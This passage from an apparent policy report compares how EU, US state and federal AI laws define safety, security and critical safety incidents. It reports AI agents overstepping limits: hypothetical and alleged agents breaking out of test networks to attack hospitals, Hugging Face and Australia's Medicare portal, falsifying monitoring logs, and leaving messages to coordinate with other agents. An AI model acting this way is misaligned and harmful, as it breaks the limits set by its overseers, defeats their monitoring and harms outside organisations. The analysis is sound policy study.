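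The language versions of the AI Act conflict in at least one place, though not over safety or security. The act defines a biometric categorisation system as one that assigns people to categories by bodily features such as their faces. In English, French and Spanish, the definition covers such a system *unless* it is a minor and technically necessary part of another commercial service, such as a shop's app that shows customers how glasses would look on them. The European Union's German text (2024) uses *sofern*, "provided that", which reverses the condition. Read literally, the German definition covers the shop's app but not a product built to guess people's religion from their faces. The act bans systems that infer religion, race or political opinions this way. The German wording would defeat that ban, so a court would almost certainly follow the other versions.

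The EU can also correct a single language version by publishing a corrigendum, as it did in October 2025 for the German text of the rule on high-risk systems already on the market (European Union, 2025). Only the texts in the EU's Official Journal are authentic. The more convenient copies that merge in later changes, such as the French one for *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689* (European Union, 2024), carry a notice to that effect.

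*Sicherheit* has a wider meaning than "safety" and includes it, so the two words do not conflict as "unless" and "provided that" do. A judge who compares the versions can therefore usually find one meaning that fits them all, and Germans can use the English text to find out which kind of *Sicherheit* the legislators probably meant. Readers of Chinese law cannot rely on English versions in this way, because the English versions of Chinese rules have no legal force.

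### Five phrases in four languages

The table compares five phrases from the English text with the European Union's French (2024), German and Spanish texts.

| English | French | German | Spanish | What marks the meaning | Doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "safety component" (Article 3) | *composant de sécurité* | *Sicherheitsbauteil* | *componente de seguridad* | A definition | Slight, over property |
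| "health and safety" (Article 3) | *la santé et la sécurité* | *Gesundheit und Sicherheit* | *la salud y la seguridad* | The noun beside it | Almost none |
| "cybersecurity" (Article 15) | *cybersécurité* | *Cybersicherheit* | *ciberseguridad* | A prefix | None |
| "safety, public security" (Article 3) | *la sûreté, la sécurité publique* | *die Sicherheit, die öffentliche Sicherheit* | *la seguridad, la seguridad pública* | An adjective; in French, also a second noun | Slight |
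| "medical or safety reasons" (Article 5) | *raisons médicales ou de sécurité* | *medizinischen Gründen oder Sicherheitsgründen* | *motivos médicos o de seguridad* | Nothing in the phrase | Real |

"Cybersecurity" is the easiest case, because the prefix means the same thing in all four languages. The EU also uses these compounds outside the AI Act. The full French and Spanish titles of its 2024 law on digital products, *Règlement sur la cyberrésilience* (2024) and *Reglamento (UE) 2024/2847* (2024), contain *cybersécurité* and *ciberseguridad*.

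Article 15 also describes the dangers instead of relying on the name. High-risk systems must be robust, meaning as resilient as possible against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. They must also withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, output or performance, for example by poisoning the training data. An engineer would call these safety and security, but the article uses "robustness" and "cybersecurity", which are distinct terms in every language in the table.

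"Safety component" matters more, because an AI system that counts as one can fall into the high-risk class, which has duties on risk management, records and human oversight. Under the 2024 definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a "safety function", or if its failure would endanger the health and safety of people or property. The legislators did not define "safety function", and in German a *Sicherheitsfunktion* could easily include keeping out hackers or burglars. One of the act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, removes part of the doubt by excluding components meant only for cybersecurity in critical infrastructure, such as water and power supplies.

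The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) filled the gap in July 2026. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. *Article 3* on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act shows the old and new definitions together. An AI system that stops a factory saw when a hand comes near the blade qualifies as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. A system that adjusts the saw's speed to save electricity does not, unless its failure could hurt someone.

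The legislators said they changed the definition because the old one might make too many systems high-risk. The change also happened to reduce a translation problem, because the new definition explains the ambiguous compound in terms of "health and safety". Some doubt remains about property, since *die Sicherheit von Eigentum* can mean protection from thieves, whereas "the safety of property" in English suggests protection from fire or collapse. This would matter for an AI burglar alarm only if the alarm were part of critical infrastructure or of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside safety assessment.

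The definition of "systemic risk", which applies to the most capable general-purpose models, lists "safety" and "public security" side by side. The German and Spanish texts therefore use the same noun twice in a row. Readers can infer that the first *Sicherheit* means something other than public security, because the drafters listed both, but they can't tell from the wording what it does mean.

The French translators avoided the repetition by using *sûreté* for "safety" in that list. Elsewhere, including in the act's first article, they translated "safety" as *sécurité*. *Sûreté* also appears in Article 5, in *mesure de sûreté*, a court order to detain a dangerous offender, which is unrelated to accidents. A French lawyer who wrongly assumed that different words meant different things would need the English text to see that *sûreté* and *sécurité* both stand for "safety".

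### Reading emotions at work

The phrase in the table's last row could affect what the act prohibits. The act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for "medical or safety reasons". Companies that break this ban face the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A supermarket chain in Madrid might want cameras that pick out nervous employees, in the hope of catching thieves. A Spanish manager would naturally use the exception's phrase, *motivos de seguridad*, for measures against theft, so the exception appears to allow the cameras. In English, few people would call preventing theft a "safety reason". The definitions of a safety component and of systemic risk don't settle the matter, because the exception uses neither term.

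A judge would compare the language versions and consider the purpose of the ban, which is to protect people in a weak position towards an employer or a school. Both steps favour the narrower English meaning. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also adopted that meaning in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which limit the exception to protecting life and health and exclude protecting property from theft or fraud. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they make the chain's reading very hard to defend.

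The Commission's test depends on what the system protects, though, so it doesn't quite match the English distinction between accident and attack. A system meant to detect that an employee was about to attack a colleague would have a security purpose if we classify by cause, because the harm is deliberate, but it might still qualify for the exception because it protects life.

### "Safety and Security" in the Code of Practice

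The act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, provides that detail. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission. In *AI Act Documents*, on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the chairs who led the drafting describe the code as a voluntary tool. Its three chapters are called "Transparency", "Copyright" and "Safety and Security". The European Commission (2025) describes the last as a set of practices for managing risks from the most advanced models.

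Companies that sign the code adopt a single "Safety and Security Framework", which they use to decide whether each major model's risks are acceptable, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) distinguishes safety from security only when it describes remedies. *Safety* measures change what a model does or who can use it, for example by filtering its training data, teaching it to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it in stages. *Security* measures protect the model and the buildings and computers that house it from theft and unauthorised access.

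This is close to the division that Cisco's researchers use, except that the drafters also put models that act against their developers under security. The insider threats they listed there include sabotage by models and attempts by models to copy out their own weights. Lin and colleagues had named only human insiders.

The drafters named four systemic risks that providers must always assess, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They classified none of the four as "safety" or "security". They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and say it may come from misalignment, deception, self-replication or a model's resistance to changes in its goals. Their chemical and biological risks include both attacks and accidents.

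Loss of control therefore has the same standing as weapons and cyberattacks, and a provider cannot exclude it by calling it a safety matter or a security matter. The Commission's announcement of the code, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives loss of control and help with biological weapons as examples of risks to "fundamental rights and safety". Kyle had called biological weapons a security risk, but a company that follows the code has to test for them whichever word is used.

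The reporting deadline also depends on what happened. BCLP, a law firm, says providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A model copying its own weights to an outside server would count as such a breach, as would a thief taking them. BCLP describes the whole duty as part of the "safety obligation", but calling it a "security" obligation would not change the deadlines. The act's general definition of a "serious incident" uses neither word and lists consequences such as death, serious harm to health and damage to the environment. American legislators have instead built their definitions around the term "safety incident".

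The chapter's title is harder to translate than its contents. Translated literally, it would be *Sicherheit und Sicherheit* in German and *seguridad y seguridad* in Spanish. In the act's list of systemic risks, the adjective "public" separates the two meanings, but the title has no adjective. A translator has to add one, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does in Spanish, or find a looser second word. French has both *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but the act uses both for "safety". None of these choices would change a company's commitments, because translating the definition of loss of control requires only the words for directing, modifying and shutting down.

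The exception to the emotion ban relies on the word *seguridad* alone, so a company could misread its duty. The code's heading hardly matters, because the drafters described each risk. But a list of risks can be incomplete, as in China's national standard, which leaves out loss of control.

To guard against omissions, the code also directs providers to look for further risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, explains that providers must work from five broad types of risk, namely risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. Its examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. A company has to judge for itself what "safety" includes when it looks for these further risks, and one that reads the word narrowly will find fewer of them.

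## American frontier AI laws: what counts as a safety incident

American legislators use "safety incident" for events that British ministers would call security matters, including thefts and cyberattacks. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring frontier AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The three laws define the term in almost identical words, but only New York and Illinois put "safety" in the title.

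### SB 1047, the "Safe and Secure" bill

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that the legislature passed it in August 2024 and that it drew on Biden's 2023 executive order, whose title also included "safe" and "secure".

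The body of the bill also paired safety with security. According to the digest in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a developer would have needed a written "safety and security protocol" before it began training a large model, and a way to shut the model down completely.

The bill defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The incident could be a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, a serious failure of the developer's controls, someone's unauthorised use of the model to cause such a harm, or the theft, escape or accidental release of the model's weights. Developers would have had to report an incident to the attorney general within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt.

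Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their report, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "much narrower than its predecessor". An earlier version of SB 53 still required a "safety and security protocol". In the final law, the same kind of document is called a "frontier AI framework". The law's title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, includes neither "safety" nor "security".

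### The definitions that three states share

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

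- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A *critical safety incident* is any one of four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
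- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to draw out this behaviour do not count.

New York's law has the same two definitions as California's because of a negotiation. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act or replace its whole text with California's law. Her compromise with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replaced much of the original text. The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of its section headings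 concerns education, despite the act's title.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The version that passed the first chamber, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definitions as the other two laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely tracks them. Illinois added a yearly independent audit, which starts in 2028 in the first-chamber version.

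### What the shared definitions leave out

The laws' largest omission is ordinary accidents. Suppose hospitals use a frontier model to read scans, and its errors kill 60 patients over a year. The deaths exceed the threshold but did not happen in a single incident, and the model did none of the three things in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer would have nothing to report unless someone argued that the errors amounted to a loss of control, which the laws do not define. California's legislators wrote in their findings that catastrophic risks could come from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but loss of control is the only malfunction among their examples. New York's legislators left out that part of the sentence.

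The wording about crimes also tends to exclude accidents, because a lawyer deciding whether a model's act would be theft if a human did it has to imagine that human's state of mind. An agent that wipes a company's records after misreading an instruction to tidy up resembles a careless clerk more than a thief. The test does not depend on whether a model can intend anything, so a developer could not escape it by arguing that software has no intentions.

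Theft of a model's weights counts as a safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model and kept them for its own use, the developer would not have to report the theft under any of the three laws, although this is close to the central case of AI security. "Property" includes intangible property, and the weights might be worth more than $1 billion, but the financial loss would not make the theft reportable, because a catastrophic risk has to involve the model itself doing something on the list. New York's legislators also specified that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to property.

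The definition has a similar gap for misuse. If a criminal closely directed a model as it broke into a payment network, the attack would not meet the definition, however much damage it did, because a human was overseeing the model. The same attack by an unsupervised model would meet the definition if the damage was large enough. British ministers cited attacks directed by criminals as a reason for renaming their institute, while the rule American state legislators wrote mainly covers attacks by unsupervised models.

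The item on deception is the only one that requires no harm, and it comes closer than anything else in these laws to naming misalignment. But the model has to deceive its developer, so lying to a customer is not enough. The episode must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether it did. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit such deception, so it would not apply if a model tampered with its monitoring during a test of its hacking skills.

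Developers have broader duties to plan than to report, so they may not have to report a theft of model weights even though they must prepare for one. In all three states, large developers' published frameworks must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders, and how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, including the risk that it will circumvent oversight. Developers must follow these frameworks, and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to do so.

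### Who receives the reports

In California, developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires. In New York, they have 72 hours to report it to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Illinois requires reports within 72 hours to both the attorney general and its emergency management agency, whose full name includes "Office of Homeland Security". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers in all three states have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

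The reporting period also starts at different times. In New York and Illinois, it can start when a developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. City & State New York (2025) reports that legislative leaders got Hochul to accept this rule. She had proposed California's 15-day deadline and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. The difference matters most when a company needs a week to work out whether its model was responsible.

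Members of the public can also report incidents, but the reports are exempt from public records laws. People outside government will see only anonymised summaries, which begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte and Trahan proposed a broader definition in their draft framework for federal AI law, dated 2 June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights, a failure of its risk-mitigation measures, or loss of control of the model. None of these requires an injury, so a developer would have to report a foreign spy's access to the weights.

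Read literally, the second item would include every successful jailbreak, and a large developer might have thousands to report each day. The draft does not list deception separately, but a model that deceived its monitors would usually have caused a risk-mitigation measure to fail.

Large developers would also have to explain how they manage the risk from a model "circumventing an oversight mechanism" when they use it internally. The duty closely follows California's, but its national reach and the penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation would be new. Licensed private auditors would check whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

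The American center would receive the reports within 15 days. The draft keeps "Standards and Innovation" in the center's name but requires it to advise the government on the "safety, security, and assessment" of advanced AI. The draft's definition of interpretability also refers to finding the causes of "deceptive, or unintended model behavior". The committee copy of H.R. 9363 has neither phrase.

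Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the draft displaced New York's reporting rule, developers would have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, but they would also have to report thefts and losses of control that New York's rule does not cover.

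The table compares SB 1047, the three state laws and the draft. The deadlines are for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life.

| Law or bill | Theft of model weights | Accidental harm | Loss of control | Model deceiving its developer | Report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if it raises the risk of critical harm | Accidental release of weights or failed controls, on the same condition | Unrequested autonomous behaviour, on the same condition | Not named | Attorney general | 72 hours |
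| California SB 53 | Only with death or injury | Not in general | Only with death or injury, or as a catastrophe | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
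| Great American AI Act draft | Yes | Only through a failed safeguard or loss of control | Yes | Not named, but probably a failed safeguard | Director of the American center | 15 days |

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft on frontier developers as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). The bill replaces the draft's item on failed safeguards with California's item on harm from a catastrophic risk, and restores the item on deception. Theft of weights and loss of control still count as incidents even if no one is injured. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four items therefore require no harm.

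Under the FRONTIER Act, an official with "security" in their title would receive reports of "safety" incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the rules and license the auditors.

Another House proposal, an amendment dated 18 June (House Rules Committee, 2026), uses "security" just as broadly. It defines an "artificial intelligence security risk" to include AI's potential to disrupt critical infrastructure with a significant effect on security, the economy or public health, and does not require an attacker. An accidental failure of an AI system that runs a power grid could therefore be a "security risk" under the amendment without being a "safety incident" in California.

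Neither the draft nor the FRONTIER Act has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add rules on containing models. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

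### One event under each definition

In a hypothetical case, a large developer tells an AI agent to look for flaws in a copy of some hospital software and to touch nothing outside the test network. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into a real hospital's computers and disables the system that schedules surgery. The hospital traces the attack and phones the developer at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. Repairs cost $20 million, but nobody is hurt.

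Under SB 1047, the developer would very probably have had to report this attack to the attorney general by noon on Thursday. The agent acted on its own, the controls failed, and an unsupervised attack on a hospital is good evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

Under the three state laws, the developer probably has nothing to report. Nobody took the model's weights. The agent carried out a cyberattack without oversight and evaded its developer's control, both on the list for catastrophic risk, but the damage was a fiftieth of the $1 billion threshold. The developer lost control of the model, but nobody was killed or injured. The item on deception applies only if the agent also deceived its developer.

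The developer would have a duty to report if the facts changed slightly and a patient's condition worsened because of a postponed operation. It would then have lost control of a model in a way that caused bodily injury, although its lawyers might argue that the delay, not the loss of control, caused the injury. The developer would have to report to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday 4 March if the hospital's call had made the injury and its cause clear, and to California by Tuesday 16 March. If other patients were still in imminent danger, it would have until noon on Tuesday 2 March to tell the police or another suitable authority.

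If instead nobody had been hurt but the agent had falsified the logs its developer used to monitor it, that could count as deception in all three states, because the test was meant to find software flaws, not to elicit deceit. It would be a safety incident only if the developer also concluded that the falsified logs showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer could argue that an attack on one hospital fell far short of that.

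The Great American draft would count the original event as both a failure of safeguards and a loss of control, and would give the developer 15 days to report it to the director of the American center. The FRONTIER Act would count it as a loss of control, reportable to the Under Secretary for AI Security.

A similar event happened in July 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. He writes that OpenAI says it learned of its "loss of control" only when Hugging Face told it days later. The attack fits the wording of the catastrophic-risk definition, but Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*,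 reports that it fell outside SB 53 and that Wiener considers this a mistake.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Bonta filed his complaint without waiting for an amendment. Its caption cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53.

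## What accidents and misalignment lose and gain under the name of security

Critics of the security label expect it to push accidents and misaligned AI off the agenda, while its defenders expect it to bring money, access to secrets and lasting political support. The table shows which dangers the text of each mandate, law or declaration covers, regardless of what work followed.

| Name | Misuse | Accidents | Misalignment or loss of control | Bias |
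|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Yes | No; left to other officials | Yes, as a risk of tomorrow | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025), now CAISSI | Yes | No | No | No |
| France's INESIA ("Evaluation and Security") | Implied by its national security leadership | Yes, as reliability | Not named | Not named |
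| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Flexible scope | Yes, in health care and robotics | Flexible scope | Possible, as an effect on society |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Not named | Yes, as reliability | Possible, as a new risk | Possible, as AI ethics |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Yes | Yes, as "dangerous" systems | Yes, as systems that hinder oversight | Not named |
| China's standard for generative AI (translated with both words) | Partly | Inaccurate medical and financial answers | No | Yes |
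| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice ("Safety and Security") | Yes | Yes, if severe | Yes | Possible, as a risk to fundamental rights |
| "Critical safety incident" laws in three American states | Mainly by unsupervised models | Not in general | Yes, above thresholds of harm or risk | No |
| Paris Call ("safety and security") | Yes | Not named | Yes | No |

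Britain offers the clearest comparison because ministers published a remit under both the safety and security names. The security remit leaves out accidents and bias, but misalignment stayed after Kyle's letter to Parliament. The American state laws also leave out most accidents, even though they have "safety" in their names.

### How dangers drop out of a security remit

A security team normally starts by asking who might attack, what they want and how they could get it, then spends its time on the most likely answers. A fault has no adversary behind it, so this method gives nobody a reason to look for it. If an AI system running a water treatment plant misread a sensor and added too much chlorine, a security reviewer who found no sign of a hacker would stop investigating.

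In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, accepted that people can debate the merit of preventing bias, but objected that the British change in scope neglected the harm that malfunctioning systems could do in water management, electricity grids, financial markets or war. It compared focusing on misuse alone to worrying only about an airplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the airplane.

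When an AI institute limits its work to security, regulators of medicine, aviation and power still investigate failures in their own fields, which they know better than an institute that tests chatbots does. But they could miss a fault in a general-purpose model that causes small failures in many fields at once. A medical regulator might see a few wrong doses and a financial regulator a few wrong loan decisions, and neither would have a reason to test the model behind both.

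Bias also clearly loses attention. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), published two weeks after the British announcement, warned that a narrower approach might leave it out. Neglecting bias could also weaken security, because adversaries can exploit a model's predictable biases to spread targeted disinformation, as Lin and colleagues point out. They add that training a model intensively to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair for ordinary users. A team told to ignore bias would be unlikely to measure any loss of fairness.

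Threats that already have victims also tend to draw attention away from those that don't. Officials can count cyberattacks every month and show ministers the total, but until 2026 they had almost no loss-of-control incidents to count. Lutnick wrote this preference into the American center's duties with the phrase "demonstrable risks", and an office that waits for a risk to be demonstrated starts its research only after something has gone wrong.

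Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society more gradually than many safety researchers do, make a serious argument for working this way. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) argues that governments should identify particular risks and build defences against each. It puts cyberattacks first, because agents can carry them out autonomously, and also calls for defences against biological and military risks. It rejects the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic.

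But they also admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and evaluating models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused the incidents of 2026 in these settings. A programme that followed their earlier list of risks would probably have missed those incidents.

The choice of word can also affect the remedies. If the danger is a malicious user, a developer can check its customers, filter their requests and protect the model's weights, and the police can prosecute hackers. If the danger is the model, the developer has to change how it trains the model or limit what it can do unsupervised. Restrictions on users would not have prevented the Australian and British incidents described below, because the users were an AI company and a government institute, which any sensible access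 rule would have allowed.

Security work can also reduce what the public learns, because an exact account of a weakness helps both people who could repair it and people who could exploit it. Lin and colleagues note that making a model more transparent to help engineers find its faults may also reveal vulnerabilities to attackers. In Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), an interview about that summer's incidents, the interviewee understood why OpenAI might not want to publish a detailed description of its test environment. But they cited the well-known security principle that "sunlight disinfects", because more people looking at a system will find more of its problems.

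The NSA's classified tests of AI models follow the more secretive tradition of security work, but the word "security" does not always lead to secrecy. Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of its own incident, with a technical report, about a week after discovering it. Australia, whose planned laws are about AI "safety", published the recommendations of its review into the OpenAI breach but not the findings.

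A security remit gives defence and interior ministries, the police and intelligence agencies a stronger claim to lead. Some of these bodies also want to use the models, and a ministry that has already planned its operations around a model has a reason to want it to pass its tests. AI Now (2025) warned that leaders who pushed ahead with frontier AI for defence risked undermining national security, and said that the technology's weaknesses "cannot be easily fixed or patched".

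Groups with less claim to expertise in security may stop taking part. In Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, a contributor calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that different communities can loosely share without agreeing on a definition. For example, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and California's SB 1047 both dealt with safe AI, but a model could meet one's standard and fail the other's. Campaigners against discriminatory software and people who fear human extinction could therefore attend the same meeting on AI safety. The term "AI security" is just as loose, but it attracts soldiers, police officers and network engineers.

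### Does securitization theory fit?

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that leaders turn something into a security issue by calling it one. They called this process *securitization*.

Securitization begins when a leader declares that something valuable, which the theory calls the *referent object*, faces a threat to its existence. The referent object may be a state, a culture, an economy or the environment. The leader says that ordinary politics is too slow and asks for emergency measures, such as secrecy or special powers. If the audience accepts this, the issue moves out of normal debate and the leader has securitized it. If not, the leader has made only a *securitizing move*. Buzan and his colleagues contrasted securitized issues with *politicized* ones, which governments handle through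 ordinary laws, budgets and arguments. They generally preferred politics, and saw security as a sign that politics had failed.

Leaders can securitize an issue without using the word "security". In the Netherlands, according to the book, mentioning dikes is enough to suggest urgency, because people there know what happens when they break. Using the word also doesn't necessarily securitize an issue.

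The British renaming is an example of this. In the theory's terms, AI remained a politicized issue. Kyle spoke at a security conference about weapons, fraud and child abuse, but he did not say that any of them threatened the country's existence. He asked for no emergency powers, left testing voluntary and explained himself to a parliamentary committee ten days later. His press release also promised economic growth.

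Yvette Cooper, Britain's foreign secretary, came closer in July 2026. *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that she said AI could be the security threat of the decade and warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting. The image suggests a catastrophe and a deadline, as the theory requires. But Cooper proposed global rules, which governments reach through slow, ordinary diplomacy.

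In the United States, government practice has moved closer to securitization theory than official rhetoric has. Trump's June 2026 order lets the director of the NSA decide which models need special attention, based on classified measurements. That removes some of the subject from public debate, although developers can still refuse to participate. A year earlier, Lutnick had spoken against securitization, complaining that people used national security as a pretext for regulation.

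The theory fits China less well. It describes leaders who need an audience's permission to break normal rules, but the Chinese Communist Party already treats many ordinary subjects as national security matters and routinely censors speech. When officials gave loss of control more space in their AI framework, they did not need to declare an emergency.

People who use the word "safety" have made much stronger securitizing moves than the ministers who replaced it. They name humanity as the thing to be protected and extinction as the threat, warn of a point after which nobody can correct the mistake, and sometimes ask governments to halt development. By renaming the institute, Kyle turned attention from this possible emergency to crimes that the police already deal with. In Britain the word "security" made AI risk sound more ordinary, whereas the usual fear is that the word makes an issue too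 exceptional for normal politics.

The theory is more helpful for asking what a policy protects. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a cybersecurity specialist writing on the forum LessWrong distinguishes several meanings of "AI security", including using AI to find flaws in software and protecting leading companies' models from theft by other countries. The specialist worries that people interested in AI safety mostly mean the second, which "changes the referent object", the thing to be protected. A policy meant to protect a company's model succeeds if it keeps spies out, even when the model is deceiving its developers. Keeping spies out solves only part of the problem if the policy is meant to protect the public.

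### What the security name can add

By 2025 the word "safety" had become a political liability with some governments, and a safety institute cannot protect anyone if a new government closes it. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) notes that the word does not appear in the G7's Statement on AI for Prosperity, and treats the statement as part of a wider shift. In February 2025 Axios reported that the US AI Safety Institute could soon face job cuts.

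The British and American bodies both survived under new names. Britain's institute passed from a Conservative government to two Labour prime ministers and kept its research on alignment. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats on a House committee voted unanimously for a bill with "Security" in its title. But Japan, South Korea and Canada have kept their institutes without changing the names, so the argument that renaming helps an institute survive is strong only where those in power dislike the word "safety". Even with its new name, the American center later lost two directors and stopped publishing.

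It is harder to show that the name brings money, since Britain's first £100 million came in 2023, before the institute had "security" in its name. Burnham's extra £500 million pays for both tests of frontier AI and defences against hackers. Work on misalignment may gain from this shared funding, because the testers get part of the money that ministers mainly want to spend on defending hospitals' computers, but it may also lose, because the hospitals' needs are more visible.

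Access to secret knowledge is a more practical advantage. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the correct answer, which governments classify and share only with people they have vetted. But Britain and the United States had already arranged such access under the old names, Britain by planning to use intelligence specialists and the United States through its TRAINS taskforce. The word "security" makes this cooperation easier to explain, and may make it easier to continue when ministers change.

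Defenders can also argue that security is the right way to think about misalignment itself. A misaligned model resembles a malicious insider, and banks, armies and intelligence agencies have long restricted and monitored employees who might betray them, without being able to read their minds.

The British institute adopted a similar principle after its July incident. It advised evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and wrote that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Kapoor and Narayanan also think extra spending on controlling agents is likely to achieve more than extra spending on aligning them, because companies have neglected existing techniques.

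The comparison with disloyal employees is limited because an employer relies on most staff being honest and on colleagues noticing when one is not. Copies of one model may all have the same fault, so they can't be relied on to report each other. In the British incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left. Precautions also do not correct a model's misalignment. A company that wants to give AI systems work too fast or too difficult for people to check still needs alignment research, and a security remit does not necessarily make anyone responsible for it.

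### The agent in the Medicare portal

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 each fit both words, "safety" and "security". The first became public in September, when Australia's government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, the agent was assigned to research medical spending. On 19 June it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

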